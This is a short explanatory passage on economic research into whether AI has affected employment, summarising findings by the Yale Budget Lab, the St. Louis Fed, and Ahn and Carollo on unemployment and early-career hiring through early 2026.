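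Other studies disagree about whether AI has affected employment. In 2025, the Budget Lab at Yale found no relationship between exposure to AI and recent changes in employment or unemployment, while a study from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis found some evidence that unemployment had risen more in exposed occupations. Several studies that Ahn and Carollo review find losses among people early in their careers. These losses could be an early sign of weaker hiring, since an employer that stops recruiting affects new entrants before existing staff.

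Ahn and Carollo estimate, with considerable uncertainty, that language models have added about 0.2 percentage points to the unemployment rate that would prevail without booms or recessions. Job finding and labour market tightness for the most affected workers began to recover in the first half of 2026. Ahn and Carollo suggest that employers may have become less uncertain about the economy and about what AI can do. A firm that is unsure whether it will soon need a worker has reason to postpone hiring, which could slow job finding even if AI never takes over the job.
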